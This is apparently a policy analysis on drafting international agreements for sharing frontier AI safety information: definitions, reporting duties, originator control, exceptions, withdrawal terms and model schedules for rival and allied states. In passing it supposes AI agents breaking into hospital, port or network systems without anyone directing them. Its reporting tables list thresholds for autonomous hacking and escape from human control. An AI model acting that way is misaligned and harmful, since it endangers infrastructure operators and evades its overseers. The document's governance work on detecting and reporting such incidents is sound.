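The announcement does not say what counts as sensitive or who decides. A finding that a new model can break into hospital networks concerns a frontier capability and is probably also sensitive. It could arrive too late if the British institute saved it for the next regular exchange, but Canadian testers without clearance might never see it if it went only through intelligence channels. The agreement should require states to send any result that could help an attacker through intelligence channels, and to send the institutes a summary within a few days.

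The renewal also shows the main advantage of an informal text, which is that ministers can expand it by announcing a new version. The 2024 version, described in the UK government's *UK-Canada science of AI safety partnership*, dealt mainly with expertise, secondments and computing resources. Less than two and a half years later, ministers added frontier risks and a secret channel. Other allies can't simply copy the arrangement, because they don't all belong to the same groups. Japan is in Pax Silica but not in the Five Eyes, while Canada is in the Five Eyes but didn't sign the San Francisco Declaration.

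### Definitions

The Council of Europe's convention defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions. This definition should last for years, but it covers a bank's fraud filter as well as a frontier model. An agreement on frontier AI could use it but limit the duties to general-purpose models that reach a stated level on tests listed in an annex.

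"Release" also needs a definition, because developers may use a strong model internally for months and then offer it to a few customers. The agreement should distinguish internal use, access for selected customers, general access and publication of the weights. Otherwise a developer could call a model "unreleased" while hundreds of companies were using it.

The San Francisco Declaration explains in a footnote that, for some participants, "super intelligence" refers to artificial intelligence. A US–China text could use a similar footnote to make the two terms equivalent for both parties.

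### A duty that someone can break

Under Article 25 of the Council of Europe convention (2024), parties "shall, as appropriate, exchange relevant and useful information" about aspects of AI that may significantly affect human rights, democracy or the rule of law, including risks that have arisen in research and in the private sector. The convention otherwise excludes most research on systems that are not yet available for use, but it explicitly keeps the duty to exchange information for these systems. A dangerous finding about an unreleased model could therefore fall within Article 25.

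"As appropriate" greatly weakens "shall", because a party that sends nothing can say that nothing seemed appropriate. Article 24 requires each party to report within two years on how it has applied the convention to governments and private actors, but not to list what it has told other parties. The convention's subject matter is also too narrow for an agreement on frontier AI. A break-in that stopped a port's cranes would have an obvious economic effect, but its effect on human rights or democracy would be harder to establish.

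A drafter can test a duty by imagining a party that sends no information for a year while its developers have several serious incidents. If the drafter can't identify a sentence the party has broken, the duty isn't binding. "Relevant", "useful", "where possible" and "intend to" can all cause this problem. A stronger clause would read, "Each party shall send every item listed in the schedule, in the detail and by the deadline stated there."

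The schedule has to give each item a trigger, a level of detail and a deadline. It also has to require any party with nothing to send in a quarter to say so in writing.

### Contact points with authority

A contact point needs legal power as well as a telephone. Its duty officer should be able to do four things without waiting for a minister:

- receive and acknowledge an alert at any hour
- order a developer to preserve its records and answer urgent questions
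- warn the operator of an affected hospital, port or network
- send the other party the facts that the schedule requires

An agreement that names only a ministry or an email address is a warning sign, as is a rule that every reply needs clearance from several departments. The parties can test the contact desk with unannounced drills. One party could send a mock alert at 3 a.m. asking whether certain traffic came from an agent of a developer in the receiving country, then measure how long a usable answer takes. An acknowledgment in five minutes followed by two days of silence would mean that the desk has staff but no authority to answer.

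Neither the San Francisco Declaration nor the UK–Canada announcement names a contact point. Britain and Canada can presumably rely on existing links between their agencies. Rival states have fewer such links, so their agreements should name the contact office and specify its powers.

### Permitted uses

The agreement should list what a recipient may do with a report, such as repair systems, warn likely victims, improve safeguards and investigate listed crimes. It should forbid the recipient from using the report to train or improve a model, or to help a domestic company compete. The ban on training should also cover accidental disclosure. An official who pastes secret test questions into a commercial chatbot may give them to its developer, which could make the test useless.

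An ally's auditors might be willing to check that officials obey these limits, but between rivals, this clause is a poor substitute for sending less detail.

### Originator control

Originator control requires the sender's consent before information is passed to each new recipient. Suppose Britain tests an unreleased American model and tells Canada that the model can break into a common type of hospital software. To warn Japan, Canada has to ask Britain, which may have to ask the developer. If Canada's request arrives on Friday evening, Japanese hospitals could remain exposed all weekend.

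The delay is avoidable if the sender settles most of these questions in advance. Each report should carry a list of the states that may see it and a short version that the recipient can pass on freely. In this case the short version might name the hospital software and the protective steps, but omit the model and the method of attack. For anything else, the sender should have to answer within 24 hours. A clause could read:

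> The recipient shall not pass an item to another state, company or international body without the sender's written consent. It may pass on the version the sender has marked for release. If lives are in immediate danger and the sender has not answered, it may send those at risk the minimum they need to protect themselves, and shall tell the sender at once.

The emergency exception weakens the sender's control, and some intelligence agencies will dislike it. But without it, a recipient may have to choose between breaking the agreement and leaving people in danger, and will probably break the agreement.

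The clause also has to cover disclosure within the recipient's country, where courts, legislatures and freedom of information laws may force an agency to release documents even if it has promised another state to keep them confidential. Each party should explain its disclosure rules before the exchange begins. The recipient should also keep a log of who has opened each item, to help trace a leak.

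### Trade secrets and personal data

Before a government sends a company's information abroad, it should confirm that it has the company's consent or the legal power to share without that consent. The agreement should require the recipient to restrict the information to named officials who don't work on industrial policy or public investment in AI. This clause would also help EU regulators meet their own confidentiality rule.

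If names or account records pass the sending state's independent review, the recipient should delete them after a fixed period unless an investigation is still open. The agreement should also require the sender to correct mistakes. If the sender discovers that an account belonged to a victim whose password had been stolen, not to the fraudster, it should have to tell every state that received the name.

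### Exceptions narrower than the duty

Every government will want an exception for national security. The Council of Europe's convention has a very broad one. A party doesn't have to apply the convention to activities related to protecting its national security interests, and matters of national defense are outside it altogether.

These exceptions could remove much of what Article 25 appears to provide, and the results that other governments most need are the easiest to withhold. Suppose a test shows that an unreleased model can break into foreign networks. The research exclusion would not stop a party from sharing the result, but the party could withhold it by calling the test a national security activity. That would be easy to argue in the US, because the NSA's director already decides which models are good enough at hacking to need special treatment.

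The drafter should test for this failure by applying the proposed exception to each item in the schedule. If a reasonable official could use the exception to withhold every item, it is wider than the duty to share. A narrower version would let a party withhold details that reveal military plans, intelligence sources or unrepaired weaknesses, but not the fact that an incident had happened or the information the other side needs to stop it. The party would also have to state each quarter how many items it had withheld.

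### Keeping the schedule current

A list that names models or tests can go out of date within months, as model rankings did between July and September 2026. Rules that make such a list hard to change are another warning sign. The Council of Europe's convention can be amended only if its Committee of Ministers approves and every party accepts the change. That is reasonable for human rights principles, but a hacking test added this way could be useless before every party had accepted it.

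The main text should contain the duties, and an annex should contain the tests, thresholds and forms. Technical officials could review the annex every six months and hold an extra review if a new model passes a test almost every time. Among allies, a proposed change could take effect after 30 days unless a set number of members objected. Between two rivals, both would have to agree to a change, and the old test would remain in force until they did. If the old test expired automatically, either side could end the duty by refusing to discuss a replacement.

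### Leaving the agreement

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) recommends exit terms for a different kind of agreement, one that limits how much computing power developers may use for training. The agreement would run for five years, with a possible two-year extension. A state could withdraw earlier because of extraordinary events if it gave four months' notice. Finke chose this notice period because the fastest construction of a frontier data center so far took about four months, so members would have time to respond if an outsider began to catch up.

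Four months' notice is short by international standards, at the 28th percentile in a set of 86 agreements that Finke cites. New START and the Biological Weapons Convention required three months, the Paris climate agreement requires a year, and the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required two years.

Four months would also suit the exchange of threshold notices, because if notices are due every quarter, any four-month period includes at least one due date. A state that decided to leave because its newest model had crossed a threshold might therefore still have to report the crossing. Incident alerts should have a longer period, perhaps a year, because they take little effort to send and are most useful when relations are bad.

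Finke's fixed term is less suitable for a reciprocal exchange. In the earlier example, State B had a reason to be honest because it expected future exchanges. If both states know which exchange will be the last, B has no future benefit to protect and will send nothing that quarter. State A can foresee this, so it has less reason to send anything the quarter before. Automatic renewal avoids setting an end date in advance.

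Requiring a state to prove that extraordinary events justify its withdrawal would also achieve little, because an unwilling member forced to stay in an information exchange can send empty reports. Finke notes that such clauses have led to disputes over whether a withdrawal was legitimate, as with North Korea's departure from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Leaving out an exit clause would be worse, because under the law of treaties a party generally can't withdraw from a treaty without one unless the parties intended to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to it.

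The agreement should also cover suspension. Russia could have withdrawn from New START on three months' notice, but it suspended its participation instead and remained a party. An AI agreement should list which duties a party may suspend and for what reasons. It could allow a party to suspend threshold notices, for example, but not incident alerts. Allies that suspend a member should still warn it of immediate danger. Limits on use and onward sharing must continue after a suspension or exit, since the former partner still has everything it received.

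### A schedule for two rivals

The following schedule is for two states that have frontier developers and little trust in each other, such as the US and China. The agreement would require each government to obtain the listed facts from its companies. The US would therefore have to turn some voluntary reporting into a legal duty.

| Item | What each state sends | When |
|---|---|---|
| Incident alert | Developer, start time, whether the activity has stopped, and traffic details that let the victim recognize it | Within 4 hours of the developer's first good reason to suspect a break-in or serious harm |
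| Incident follow-up | The agent's task, any data taken and evidence that nobody directed it | Within 7 days, with updates |
| Unreleased models | Yes or no: has any model crossed the agreed threshold for autonomous hacking, help with biological weapons or escape from human control? | Every quarter |
| Open-weight release | Notice that a model above a threshold is about to become public | 7 days before release |
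| Released models | Full scores, with the model version, settings and margin of error | Within 30 days of a government test |
| Criminal misuse | Patterns and server addresses for a closed list of offenses; names only after independent review | Addresses within 24 hours, patterns within 2 weeks |
| Testing and safety methods | Designs and known errors, without dangerous prompts | At expert meetings twice a year |
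| Left out | Unpublished weights, training secrets, military uses, exact scores for unreleased models, computing power figures and distillation complaints | |

### A schedule for a group of allies

The schedule for allies assumes members have independent courts, secure links and a record of keeping one another's secrets. Some members have no frontier developer, so each promises only the test results it holds and has permission to share.

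| Item | What each state sends | When |
|---|---|---|
| Incident alert | The same facts that rivals send | Within 4 hours of the developer's first good reason to suspect |
| Incident evidence | Relevant agent records, to members that can analyze them securely | Within 7 days |
| Unreleased models | Full scores, the test method and planned release dates | Within 7 days of a result, or at once if the danger is urgent |
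| Dangerous prompts | The exact text, to members that will repeat the test or repair the safeguard | On request |
| Encryption weaknesses | Names of affected systems, but not the method of attack | At once, first to members that depend on those systems |
| Break-ins at AI companies | How the intruder got in and how to stop a similar attack | Within 24 hours of confirmation |
| Criminal misuse | Patterns, indicators and, after independent review, account records | Indicators within hours, patterns within 2 weeks |
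| Forecasts and computing power | Estimates with their main assumptions | Twice a year |
| Left out | Unpublished weights, training secrets and details of military systems | |

The first incident alert is the same in both schedules because a port needs the same facts to stop an intruder, whoever sends them. Full agent records would help an ally find other victims but could show a rival how the developer builds its agents, so after the first alert the rival gets only the facts it needs to judge whether the break-in was deliberate.

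Allies receive exact scores for unreleased models because they can use the scores to plan defenses and can often repeat the test. Between rivals, exact scores would reveal who was ahead, and neither side could safely believe figures it couldn't check. Exchanging results quarterly also lets rivals hide a lead of a few weeks. Allies have less need to hide such a lead, so they can exchange results within days.

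The rivals' schedule has a separate notice for open-weight releases because a yes-or-no answer doesn't include the date a model will become public. Allies already receive planned release dates with the test results. Full scores for released models appear only in the rivals' schedule because allies will have exchanged most of them before release.

Dangerous prompts, encryption weaknesses and accounts of break-ins are too useful to attackers to share with a rival. Allies need them to repair their own systems, but each item goes only to members that can use it. Forecasts and figures on computing power help allies plan, but a rival could use them to judge how fast it has to race. However, two rivals that agreed to limit training would have to add figures on computing power to the list of information they share.

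Rivals exchange server addresses more slowly than allies because each will want to remove clues about how it found the addresses. Allies with independent courts can also send account records after a routine review, while rivals should treat sharing any name as exceptional. An agreement needs to exclude distillation complaints only if it is between rivals that disagree about whether copying a model's answers is wrong.
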